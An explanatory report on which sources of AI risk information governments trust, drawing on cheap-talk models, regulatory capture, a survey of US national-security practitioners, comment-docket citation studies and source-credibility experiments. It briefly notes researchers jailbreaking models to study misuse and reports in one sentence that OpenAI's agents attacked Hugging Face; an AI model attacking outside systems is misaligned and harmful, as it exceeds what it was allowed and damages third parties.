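# Which sources of AI risk information governments trust: independent researchers, intelligence agencies and AI companies

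## Three kinds of source and what makes one credible

Few ministries or regulators have the staff or access to test an advanced AI system in depth, so governments usually rely on others to tell them how dangerous it is. An industry source is a company that develops or sells AI systems, one of its employees, or one of its test reports. An intelligence source is an intelligence or security agency whose evidence is wholly or partly secret. An independent source is a researcher or organization that neither builds the system nor gains from a particular finding.

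Officials' trust in a source matters most when the claim is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because outsiders find those claims hardest to check. Few researchers have measured this trust directly. Much of what can be said about it is inferred from what governments did after hearing a claim, but governments act for many reasons besides belief.

### Where a claim comes from

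One example is the question of whether a certain model could give real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The developer can test the model with its safeguards switched off, and the developer's staff have usually worked with the model for months before anyone else sees it. The developer publishes its answer in a system card, a report on the model's tests and the risks they found. By July 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI had raised their own ratings of this risk for new models.

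An intelligence agency may know little about the model but a good deal about who wants a weapon. For instance, it may have intercepted messages in which members of a group discuss what a chatbot told them. Officials outside the agency normally see its conclusion but not the messages.

A university researcher can put the question to the released model like any other customer. But to measure misuse properly, she often has to jailbreak the model, which means getting around its safeguards. This breaks many developers' terms of service, so she risks a ban or a lawsuit. In 2024, some 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such work.

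Many sources mix these kinds. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the British government founded in 2023, is a public body that publishes many of its results, but it relies on developers for access to unreleased models. The US Commerce Department has a similar testing centre, CAISI, which it renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a company's model, usually with access granted by that company. The company may also pay the evaluator, allow it only a few days for testing, or keep a veto over what it publishes. A company may also brief officials in secret, which leaves outsiders unable to inspect the evidence for a claim in which the company has a commercial interest. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on who pays, who controls access and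 who decides what is published.

### What a listener needs from a source

Source credibility is how far a listener expects a source to know the truth and to report it. Competence depends on what the source is in a position to know. Honesty, in this sense, depends less on the source's character than on what it would say if the truth were inconvenient, given what it stands to gain or lose. A listener who can't predict that may still be able to verify the claim by means that don't depend on the source.

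AI companies know the most about their own models, but they also have the most at stake in whether those models are judged safe. This can bias their findings even if their staff are honest, because the company chooses which tests to run and when to stop looking for risks.

Intelligence agencies can be the only source on what an adversary is doing, but that doesn't make them good judges of an AI model. They also have interests of their own, such as protecting their informants and keeping the confidence of the ministers they serve. Outsiders can hardly check their claims. A minister with the right clearance can question the analysts, but a foreign government can only accept or reject their conclusions.

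Independent researchers are the easiest to check, because they publish their methods and others can repeat the work. Their weakness is limited access to the models. This hardly matters when a researcher with an ordinary account shows that a model can do something dangerous, but it weakens a finding that the model can't, because someone with more time and a version without safeguards might have succeeded. Independent researchers also have their own interests, since they compete for grants and attention, and some would lose standing if their view of AI risk proved wrong.

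### Advice from an expert with a stake

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the standard analysis of how much a decision-maker, such as an official, can learn from someone who knows the answer and has a stake in it. It models cheap talk, meaning messages that the sender loses nothing by sending, that bind nobody and that can't be verified.

Suppose a company knows how safe its model is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an official must decide how much freedom to allow. The official wants the freedom to match the model's safety, but the company wants a little more. If the official believed exact figures, a company whose model scored 0.50 would report 0.55. The official would learn to subtract 0.05, the company would add more, and soon the official could learn nothing from exact figures.

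Broad safety ratings from a company can be credible even when exact figures would not be. Suppose the only possible ratings are "unsafe", "middling" and "safe". Most companies want officials to think their system is slightly safer than it is, but moving up a rating would shift officials' view much further than that, so they pick the accurate one.

The algebra is short, and Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a lecture for students at MIT, goes through it. Let every safety level θ between 0 and 1 be equally likely, and let a be the freedom that the official grants. The official loses (θ − a)² and the company loses (θ + b − a)², where b is the company's bias. Economists call this the uniform-quadratic case. An official who learns only that θ lies in some interval does best to choose the midpoint. A company exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two words,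 so its ideal point, b above the boundary, has to lie halfway between the two midpoints. It follows that each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. With N intervals, the lengths add up to 1 only if the lowest has length 1/N − 2(N − 1)b, and since a length must be positive,

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) lists the resulting thresholds. The bias must be below 1/4 for two messages, below 1/12 for three and below 1/24 for four. A bias of 0.05 therefore allows three messages. At 0.25 or more, the company can convey nothing, however much it knows.

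With b = 0.05, "unsafe" covers the range from 0 to about 0.13, "middling" runs up to about 0.47, and "safe" covers everything above. The official responds to these with 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73 respectively. A company at 0.20 would like a response of 0.25, and "middling" gets it closest. The official learns much less from the reassuring "safe", which covers more than half the scale, than from an admission of "unsafe", which covers about an eighth.

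As the bias grows, the company's advice quickly becomes less informative. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) works through the case of b = 0.1, where only two words remain, with the boundary between them at 0.3. The official's average squared error is then about 0.031, compared with 0.083 with no advice and 0.016 with the three words that b = 0.05 allows. The company would also be better off if officials could believe it, because its expected loss equals the official's error plus b².

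There is also always an outcome in which nobody communicates. If the official ignores every message, the company has no reason to choose its words carefully, so the official is right to ignore them. Distrust can therefore persist even when the two sides' interests nearly coincide. Dean (2017) notes in *Cheap Talk* that ruling out this outcome takes something more, such as a penalty for lying.

Someone who only wants to make a sale may still be believable about which of two products is better. In an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh that Wolitzky presents, a seller who names the better of two goods raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer gains as well. By analogy, a developer might be believable about which of two risks is worse, but not about how bad either one is. Wolitzky doubts how robust the seller example is, because the seller is indifferent between the messages,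 and any slight preference for one good could make the recommendation uninformative.

Asking two experts can also help. If both know the truth and the official can respond to any disagreement between them with a decision that both dislike, each does best to be honest. Wolitzky grants that such a decision may not exist. In AI policy, for example, the threat of tight restrictions would do little to keep a tester honest if the tester would welcome them.

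Evidence that the official can verify changes the problem most. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* credits Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) with originating models in which a source can withhold information but not lie. An official who knows that a company could have shown a good test result can then take its silence as a sign of a bad one.

### Two reports about the same model

Officials usually hear from more than one source, and they can easily misjudge how much the second one adds. In an invented example, an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has some dangerous capability. The company says it does. From experience, the official expects this company to make such a claim in 80% of cases where it is true and 40% of cases where it is false, perhaps because bold claims attract investors. An outside tester makes such a claim in 80% of true cases and 5% of false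 ones.

If 100 of 1,000 such models can do X, and the company says "yes" for 80 of them and for 360 of the 900 that can't, its "yes" is right 80 times in 440, or about 18%. The tester also says "yes" for 80 of the 100 but for only 45 of the 900, so its "yes" is right 80 times in 125, or 64%. Both are equally good at spotting the capability, so the difference comes entirely from how often each says "yes" for models that can't do X.

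| What the official hears | True cases (of 100) | False cases (of 900) | Chance that the model can do X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company says yes | 80 | 360 | 18% |
| Tester says yes | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Both say yes, errors independent | 64 | 18 | 78% |
| Both say yes, company's data mislead the tester in half of the company's false alarms | 64 | 180 | 26% |
| Both say yes, tester repeats the company's finding | 80 | 360 | 18% |

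The 78% figure holds only if the errors are independent, meaning that, given the truth, a mistake by the company makes a mistake by the tester no more likely. A tester who worked from the company's logs, or on tasks the company picked, doesn't meet that condition. If those materials mislead the tester in half of the company's false alarms, the probability after two agreeing reports is only 26%. If the tester merely restated the company's result, the probability stays at 18%, because the official has heard the same report twice. This can happen even if the tester is scrupulous and unpaid, because the problem is where the data came from. An official who reads only the two reports' conclusions can't tell whether the probability is 78% or 18%.

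Disagreement is informative too. If the company says "yes" and an independent tester says "no", the chance falls to about 4%, below the official's starting estimate.

### Warnings that cost something

A claim against interest is a statement that would harm whoever makes it if believed, so it is harder to explain as self-serving. Suppose a company is reluctant to admit danger and says "yes" in only 50% of cases where the danger is real and 2% of cases where it isn't. The company is a poor alarm because it stays quiet about half of the real dangers, but by the same arithmetic, a "yes" from it raises the official's estimate that the danger is real from 10% to about 74%. Wolitzky reports related work on cheap talk by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, which starts from the intuition that a source known to push in one direction can credibly confess to the opposite extreme.

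A costly signal, by contrast, is one the sender pays for whether or not anyone believes it. It is credible when sending it costs more if the message is false. The usual example is a manufacturer's warranty, which costs little to offer on a product that rarely breaks. The sender can also simply waste money. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, by Kartik, studies Austen-Smith and Banks's version of Crawford and Sobel's model, in which the sender may destroy money as well as talk. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent is holding back a finished product. If the model is harmless, the firm gives up safe revenue by waiting. If the model is dangerous, waiting also avoids the harm and the lawsuits, so a delay lends a warning some weight. It lends much less if the firm lacked the computing power to serve customers anyway.

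When a company warns about its own product, as Anthropic did in 2026 with its Mythos models, the warning is sometimes a claim against interest, because it can frighten off customers and draw regulators' attention. But calling a model dangerously capable also means calling it very capable, which investors and military buyers may like to hear. And if the warning leads to expensive safety rules, a large firm can afford them more easily than its smaller rivals can.

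An official who can't tell which motive is at work has to average over them. Suppose the speaker is equally likely to be the reluctant company just described or the eager one from the earlier example (80% and 40%). A "yes" then raises the 10% to only about 26%, rather than 74%, so a sincere company is believed less because the other kind exists. Blume and colleagues describe a similar result from Morgan and Stocken's variant of the cheap-talk model. The listener is unsure whether the expert is biased upwards, and an unbiased expert can convey the truth exactly only when the true value is low enough. If that value is the level of danger, an honest developer could be precise about small risks but would struggle to be precise about large ones. Experiments that put different source labels on the same claim can test whether real listeners discount in this way.

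### Capture

The suspicion that a company warns of risks in order to shape the rules is part of an older worry about regulatory capture, in which regulated firms steer regulation to their own benefit. Some definitions are much wider. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines capture as "the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms". That would cover almost any successful lobbying, and it isn't much help in judging whether a particular warning is sincere.

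AI looks prone to regulatory capture because the technology changes fast and a few firms hold most of the resources. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) notes that regulators rely heavily on technical expertise that the regulated firms are often best placed to produce. It also cites Yew and Judge, who argue that technical claims about AI safety can divert oversight towards voluntary standards that suit the firms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that capture need not be corrupt. It adds that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies and other established groups, so an official who discounts what AI firms say should also ask what the firms' opponents stand to gain.

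Capture is hard to prove, because a rule that a firm likes may also be a good rule. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter for the view that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not establish capture. The *Conclusion* of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* goes further, arguing that past claims of capture were often greatly exaggerated because courts, the press and public comment procedures protect many agencies from it.

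Information capture can occur despite some of those defences. The term comes from *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) and means capture through the volume and complexity of the information that participants supply. US law requires an agency to consider every comment it receives on a proposed rule but places almost no obligation on commenters to be brief or clear. Letters, technical annexes and petitions accumulate until groups with less money drop out because they can no longer afford to read the file. The remaining party can then prevail by outlasting the others, without having to persuade anyone. Wagner stresses that this can happen even to officials who are determined to resist, and even when the dominant firms don't intend it.

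An official can deeply distrust a company and still rely on its account because nobody else has had time to write a different one. Full disclosure does not prevent this. A very long system card may be accurate on every page, but outsiders can check it only if they have time to read it.

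## What US officials say about AI companies' claims, and what evidence regulators receive

Some US national-security practitioners similarly describe their government as dependent on AI companies. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 of them for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank. Of these, 87% serve or have served in the US government, half of them for at least ten years. Among those with government experience, 47% had worked at the Defense Department, 36% at the State Department, 21% in an intelligence agency and 17% in Congress. Only 9% had worked at the Commerce Department, which runs the testing centre CAISI.

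IST collected the survey answers between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Tkeshelashvili, quoted in Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, says the survey opened just after Anthropic announced its Mythos model and closed just before news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Respondents had therefore heard Anthropic's warning about its own model, but not the incident reports that AI companies published later that summer.

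### What practitioners wrote

The answers most relevant to companies come from an optional open question about the biggest gap in the national-security community's understanding of AI. Respondents most often said the community underestimates how fast the technology is moving. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others said colleagues had only just started to discuss questions that specialists raised years ago.

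Many also said that the government has too few people with technical skills, especially at senior levels, and so relies on what its suppliers say. One described policymakers as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Another warned that companies could use this reliance to shape policy for profit. Some thought the products already fell short of the companies' claims. One complained that AI companies promise everything, but "their models fail drastically in NatSec settings today".

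Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that the government can't test AI systems for itself, which leaves officials to take claims about capability "on faith rather than measurement". They blamed years of low spending on testing, the lack of any independent evaluation process and the lack of reliable benchmarks for the most capable models.

In these answers, respondents mostly suspect companies of overstating what their products can do. Several said that firms bend the definition of artificial general intelligence to attract investment. The most common complaint in the same survey, however, was that officials underestimate AI's progress. The two views are compatible, and one respondent wrote that the community overestimates AI in some areas and underestimates it in others. But an official who discounts everything a company says about capability, to correct for hype, will also discount a true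 report that a model has become dangerous.

Despite distrust of companies' sales pitches, several respondents favoured sharing information between government and industry, though they also asked for more government-funded research into AI's limits. In a separate multiple-choice question about gaps in the country's defences against AI threats, 38% picked public-private coordination, behind only speed of response (59%) and legal frameworks (48%).

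The open question didn't mention companies, so respondents brought them up unprompted. That suggests the worry is real for the people who voiced it, but the report describes how many did only with words such as "many" and "several", not a number. The researchers used language models to help find themes in the answers and then read all the answers themselves.

The survey shows only that an unstated number of practitioners believe the government can't verify AI companies' claims. Cybersecurity Dive made this sound firmer by listing the inability itself among the survey's key findings. Whether the government can verify the claims depends partly on CAISI, whose work has moved from public reports to classified assessment.

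### What the multiple-choice answers add

Respondents rated several ways of reducing catastrophic AI risk on a five-point scale. Testing and evaluation ranked highest, with 74% giving it a four or a five, though a summary box elsewhere in the report gives the figure as 79%. Technical safeguards followed at 69%, and international coordination came last.

The published figures don't separate tests that developers run from tests that the government or an outside evaluator runs, so a respondent thinking of a company's system card and one thinking of a government laboratory could both have given testing a five. Together with the open answers, the result suggests that practitioners want more outside testing, but it doesn't measure how much more they would trust it than developers' own tests.

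The survey provides less information about intelligence agencies as a source, and its closest result is about how AI may affect their evidence. When respondents were asked to rank the threats from AI-enabled information operations, 55% chose AI-generated intelligence products that could sway decisions in a crisis. Slightly fewer chose the risk that intelligence agencies will lose confidence in their own intercepts and images. These practitioners evidently expect secret evidence to become harder to trust as forgeries improve, but they weren't asked how much they trust it now.

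### Who answered, and what nobody asked them

IST sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and respondents' referrals, and offered $150 to those who finished. Sixteen people answered in an interview, where they may have felt some pressure to sound responsible. All respondents were based in the United States. The report acknowledges that this was a convenience sample, which probably contains too many people who already see AI as an important policy issue. A larger sample recruited through the same networks would probably lean the same way, so size doesn't correct this problem, although the report's foreword suggests that it guarded against bias in either direction.

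The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, supported the survey and partnered with IST on the wider project. In 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. IST doesn't sell AI models and says its supporters don't determine its conclusions, but the institute had reason to welcome a finding that officials are worried.

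More importantly, the survey can't rank the three kinds of source, because none of its 58 findings compares companies with academics or intelligence agencies. The report's trust scale measures how far respondents would trust AI systems with tasks in nuclear command and control, not how far they trust sources of information. A respondent who wrote that companies exaggerate may think the same of academics, or may still consider companies the best source available.

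Many elected officials feel poorly equipped to judge claims about AI from any source. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, from counties, municipalities and townships across the country. Of these officials, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. Even so, support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two surveys, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT.

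The study's main findings cover the effects officials expect from AI and the policies they favour, but not which sources they trust. A direct ranking of trust in companies, intelligence agencies and independent researchers would need a question that names all three, and neither survey reports one among its main results.

### What commenters cite to regulators

Tran and colleagues studied the evidence that reaches officials through dockets. When a US agency proposes a rule or asks for information, it opens a docket, a public file to which anyone can send a comment. The researchers collected 40 dockets on AI from ten federal agencies, and kept only those that had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. They also removed duplicates from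 mass campaigns and files with no readable text, which left 2,664 comments.

They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to count the sources that each comment cited by picking out links, footnotes and reference-list entries. In a test on 101 documents that the researchers had marked up by hand, the model found 81% to 90% of the items, depending on their type, and about four in five of the items it returned were correct.

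Simple rules sorted most of the citations, such as counting any address ending in .gov as a government resource. A second model, Claude Opus 5, looked up the rest. The researchers checked 623 of its confident answers and found that 620 were right. Sorting the commenters was less reliable. The tool that gave each organisation an industry code was right in 84 of 100 test cases, although some of the errors may not have changed an organisation's broad group.

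Of the 26,540 resulting citations, just over half were to websites, a fifth to research articles, slightly fewer to government resources and 6% to legal sources.

Businesses submitted the most comments (709) but cited relatively little. For a comment of typical length, the statistical model predicts about four citations from a business and more than nine from a university or a civil-society group. The table shows how often each group cites each kind of source in comments of equal length, with business set at 1.

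| Commenter | All citations | Research articles | Government resources | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59* | 1.19* |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84* |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 1.13* | 2.29 | 3.33 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

*The difference from business could be due to chance.

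The gap is widest for research, where universities cite about eight times as many articles as businesses do, with a plausible range from under five to almost fifteen times. The paper's abstract says that government, university and civil-society commenters all cite significantly more legal sources than businesses do, but in the detailed results only civil society and trade associations clearly do. One of the detailed tables also lists 26 dockets, while the rest of the paper has 40, so the exact figures call for some caution.

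Trade associations usually speak for companies. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms write fairly informal comments and leave the legal argument to their associations. If so, the low counts for businesses understate what industry as a whole submits to regulators.

### Citing one's own work

An official might reasonably discount a source that mainly cites itself. Tran and colleagues found that about half of the business comments on AI cited the commenter's own material at least once, but this rate wasn't reliably different from that of other groups. They had expected businesses to cite themselves more than other groups did, as earlier research had found with food companies.

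Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 38 organisations made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations, or about 55%. They were thirteen civil-society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations, so an official looking for self-citation would do better to check an organisation's reference list than to go by its sector.

Counting only research articles, universities cited themselves the most, in 40% of cases, compared with about 16% for businesses. Part of that gap may come from the method, which detects authors' employers more easily in academic papers than on websites. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory, and it rests on only 117 business self-citations.

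Preprints made up 42% of all citations to research, and the share didn't differ reliably between groups once the model adjusted for comment length and repeat commenters. Because every group relies heavily on work that hasn't been peer reviewed, an official can learn little from whether a study in these files was peer reviewed about whether it is company or independent research.

### Whether this counts against information capture

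Companies cite less technical literature in their public comments than other commenters do, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were winning by overwhelming officials with it. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

However, the study's method leaves out much of what Wagner meant by information capture, which works through volume. The comparison holds length constant, so it misses the burden on an official who has to read sixty pages from a company, even if those pages have few footnotes. The researchers also excluded every attachment after the first. They found that these were mostly duplicates and supporting material such as research papers, but Wagner was worried about supporting material too.

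A count of citations is also only a rough measure of evidence. A company can describe its own test results in a comment without citing anything, and those results may be what the regulator lacks. The study classes a technical report on a company's website as a website, the same category as a blog post. The study's results therefore show that businesses refer less to outside sources, but not that they give regulators less information.

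The paper also calls civil-society groups "honest brokers", a term from the political scientist Roger Pielke for experts who widen the range of options before a decision-maker. It calls businesses "issue advocates", who narrow that range. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the data show the number and kind of sources each comment cites but not which policies it supports. A campaign group can cite fifty varied sources in favour of a single option. The researchers acknowledge that their measures are only indirect.

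Comments are also just one way to reach an official. Tran and colleagues cite earlier work which found that AI companies have a large advantage in lobbying, media coverage and testimony to Congress. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe research which found that organised groups tend to submit huge comments, apparently to build a record for later lawsuits, and other studies which found that the same kinds of group are influential before the formal comment period begins. A company that has already briefed an agency in private has less reason to cite evidence in its public comments, so companies whose comments contain few citations could have either little influence or a lot.

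### What agencies do with the comments

Most evidence on how officials use comments comes from fields other than AI. Tran and colleagues summarise a survey by Topazian and colleagues of 115 former regulators at the US Environmental Protection Agency, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. Their answer is the closest thing to a direct statement from regulators about what persuades them. It is more about what a comment contains than who sent it, but the two are hard to separate when only the regulated company has the data.

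Former regulators may also describe the process too favourably. Love, whose study Tran and colleagues also describe, analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. When an agency cited a comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to protect the rule in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

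The law gives agencies good reason to respond to companies' comments. According to *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, judges used to treat an agency's duty to respond as part of deciding whether a rule was arbitrary, until the Supreme Court described it about a decade ago as a separate procedural duty. An agency that expects a lawsuit from a large company will therefore answer that company's points carefully, whether or not it believes them, so how often an agency mentions AI companies is a poor measure of its trust in them.

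Changes to the rule are a better sign, though they vary a lot in importance. *When Will They Listen?* examines rules with large economic effects and finds that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Agencies granted requests to clarify the wording more than half the time, but granted requests to change the substance significantly less often. They wrote their most detailed replies to objections about a rule's legal basis, but rarely changed policy in response to those objections.

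Researchers also disagree about whether businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Tran and colleagues report that early studies found little sign of it, while later studies with more data found that businesses did. The AI dockets can't yet settle the question, because many of the 40 haven't produced a regulation to compare with the comments. Even when businesses get what they ask for, the agency may have found their argument persuasive, feared a lawsuit or lacked other information.

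Politics also affects which evidence the government uses. In 2021 the Biden administration issued a memorandum telling agencies to base decisions on the best available science. The Trump administration withdrew it in 2025 and issued its own order on "gold standard science", under which research should be reproducible and transparent. Neither document covers how to treat a finding about an unreleased model that only its developer can examine.

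Independent research doesn't automatically reach both parties. Furnas and colleagues, as Tran and colleagues report, examined the science cited by congressional committees and by think tanks aligned with each party, and found that only 5% of the cited papers were cited by both sides. That figure covers policy in general, and some of the gap could arise because the two sides work on different questions. But if AI follows the same pattern, a paper that anyone can check may still reach only one party's officials, and those officials may already have agreed with it.

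## Experiments and polls on whether the source of a claim changes its effect

An experiment can separate the effect of a source from the effect of its message by showing people the same text attributed to different sources. Citation counts and surveys of officials can't do this, because companies and academics rarely make the same claim. Hovland and Weiss ran a classic version of the experiment with students in a Yale history course, reported in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951).

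### The same article under two names

The students read four short articles, each ending with the name of its supposed author or publication. One discussed whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine. Some students saw it attributed to Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and others to *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. In a questionnaire five days earlier, 94% of the class had rated Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1% for *Pravda*. The other articles covered the sale of antihistamines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Each article had versions for and against, using much the same facts, and either source could plausibly have written either version.

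The researchers passed off the first questionnaire as a national opinion survey, so that students wouldn't connect it with the reading. They asked for the students' opinions again straight after the reading and, without warning, four weeks later. The main results come from the 61 students who attended all three sessions. The table shows how often students moved from their first answers towards an article's view, minus how often they moved away from it.

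| Topic | Trusted source, straight after | Distrusted source, straight after | Trusted source, four weeks later | Distrusted source, four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antihistamines | 23% | 13% | 16% | 20% |
| Atomic submarines | 36% | 0% | 20% | 14% |
| Steel shortage | 23% | −4% | 11% | 12% |
| Cinemas | 13% | 17% | 3% | 10% |
| All four | 23% | 7% | 12% | 14% |

Immediately after the reading, the trusted sources had changed more than three times as many opinions as the distrusted ones. The effect varied a lot by topic, and on cinemas a film-gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine, but each topic had only 25 to 36 readings per source. The students took in what the distrusted sources said, such as the article on submarines attributed to *Pravda*, but were less likely to accept it. They answered 82% of factual questions correctly after reading a distrusted source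 and 84% after a trusted one.

Four weeks later the difference had gone, because the trusted sources had lost about half of their effect and the effect of the distrusted ones had doubled. Psychologists call the delayed gain for distrusted sources the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggest that readers remember an argument but gradually stop connecting it with its author, and so lose their reason for rejecting it. Their evidence for this is incomplete. After four weeks, the students who had initially disagreed with a distrusted source were the least able to name it (55% could), but there were too few of them to test whether those who forgot the name were also those who changed their minds.

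Hovland and Weiss didn't expect a sleeper effect where a source and its position are so closely linked that people think of them together. A company's warning about its own model is probably such a case, since it is hard to remember the warning without remembering the company. People could more easily forget who made a general claim, such as that chatbots will soon help amateurs make weapons.

The experiment also didn't test the article without a named source, so it can't show whether Oppenheimer's name made the article more persuasive or *Pravda*'s made it less so. If the effect comes mostly from distrusted names, a company would gain little from a famous endorser but a good deal from keeping its own name off a report.

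### Doctors reading drug trials

Doctors are closer to officials than students are, because they make decisions using research that companies often pay for. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues gave 269 US specialists in internal medicine summaries of three invented trials of invented drugs. Each summary listed the funder as a large drug company or the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or listed no funder. The trials also had three levels of rigour, with differences such as sample size and the number of patients who dropped out.

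When a trial summary named a company as the funder, the odds of a doctor reporting greater confidence in the results were 29% lower than when it named no funder, and the odds of greater willingness to prescribe the drug were 32% lower. Rigour had a larger effect. Moving from a medium-rigour to a high-rigour trial roughly tripled the odds of greater willingness to prescribe, enough to more than offset the effect of company funding.

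Doctors disagreed about whether it was fair to discount company trials. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* argues that doing so may be rational, because readers can't see withheld data, unpublished failures or ghostwriting. If these problems are more common in company trials, readers should trust those trials less even when the methods look the same, though nobody knows how much less. The same reasoning applies to an AI company's system card.

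However, NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) explains that the participants knew the trials were invented and the study was about funding. This may have led them to pay more attention to the funder. Two later studies hid their purpose, and neither found a clear effect.

*Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which 354 French general practitioners each read a summary of a real company-funded trial. A third of the summaries named the funder, a third also listed the researchers' financial ties, and a third mentioned neither. On a scale from 0 to 10, confidence was 0.2 points higher with the funder named and 0.4 points lower with both disclosures than with neither, and either difference could be due to chance. The study was only large enough to detect a big effect, so it can't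 rule out a drop of up to 1.3 points. Some doctors may also have assumed that a company had paid for the trial even when the summary didn't say so.

The second study, *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019), tested 395 Dutch psychiatrists with an invented trial of an antipsychotic drug. They rated the trial's credibility at 4.6 out of 10 when the summary disclosed company funding and 4.8 when it didn't, which is not a reliable difference. Yet the same psychiatrists agreed strongly that a drug company can influence a study's results, with an average score of 8.0 out of 10. They were suspicious of companies in general but didn't apply that suspicion to the summary they read. The national-security practitioners who told IST that AI companies exaggerate could likewise still accept a particular company report.

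The Dutch study also came close to testing whether claims are more credible when they go against the source's interest. Half of the psychiatrists read that the new drug worked better than the standard one, and half read that it worked no better and had important side effects. They found the disappointing result more credible, at 5.1 against 4.3. If they had been considering the funder's motives, this difference should have been larger when a company had paid for the trial, but it was about the same whether or not one had. They seem to have distrusted good news regardless of who funded the trial. However, each version had only about a hundred readers, so the study could have missed a modest gain in credibility for companies that report bad news.

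The results may conflict because the American doctors each read three summaries with different funders, which made the contrast obvious, while the French and Dutch doctors each read one. An official who meets a company's staff is in roughly the same position as the American doctors, while one who reads a ten-page briefing with the company's name in a footnote is closer to the Dutch doctors.

### Officials reading research

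Experiments on officials have varied the evidence but not its source. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two in Brazil. In the first, 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores. They could then see the result of a real study by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. They gave up more for large studies than for small ones, but no more for studies from developing countries than for American ones. Most of those who saw a result moved their estimates towards it, though about a quarter didn't change them.

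In the second experiment, which looked at policy, the researchers invited about half of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the municipalities whose mayors weren't invited were using such letters. Attending the session made a municipality ten percentage points more likely to use them.

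The result shows that research can change what a government does, at least when the policy is cheap and simple. It doesn't show how much the source contributed, because every mayor at the session heard the findings from the same organisers, the mayors' own association and researchers from well-known universities. Hjort and colleagues concede that a bare recommendation from the same organisers might have worked as well, and they leave the credibility of different sources to future research.

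Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied people lower down, including programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. They surveyed 162 officials, aid workers and researchers at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank, and reached others by video and at the banks' headquarters. They varied the size and precision of the research results that people saw, but not who had produced them. They then compared people's new estimates with the standard rule for combining an old estimate with a new result:

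new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate),

where k is the variance of the old estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the study's own. Variance here measures uncertainty. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 3 points, with a variance of 4, and a study then finds a rise of 5. If the study is precise, with a variance of 1, k is 0.8 and the official should now expect 4.6. If it is imprecise, with a variance of 16, k is 0.2 and the new estimate should be only 3.4.

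Participants gave this difference too little weight. They also changed their views more when a result was better than they expected than when it was worse. Vivalt and Coville calculate that the two errors together could lead someone to expect almost 10% more from a programme than the rule would justify, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. The researchers in the sample had similar biases to the officials, but the officials were more certain at the start, even though they knew the programmes less well.

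Distrust of a source could enter the same formula in two ways. An official could treat a company's figures as less precise, which lowers k, or could assume that they are biased in one direction and correct for that first. Only an official who corrects for bias gives extra weight to a claim against the company's interest, such as an admission of danger. Vivalt and Coville's data can't show which of these officials do, because the researchers named no sources.

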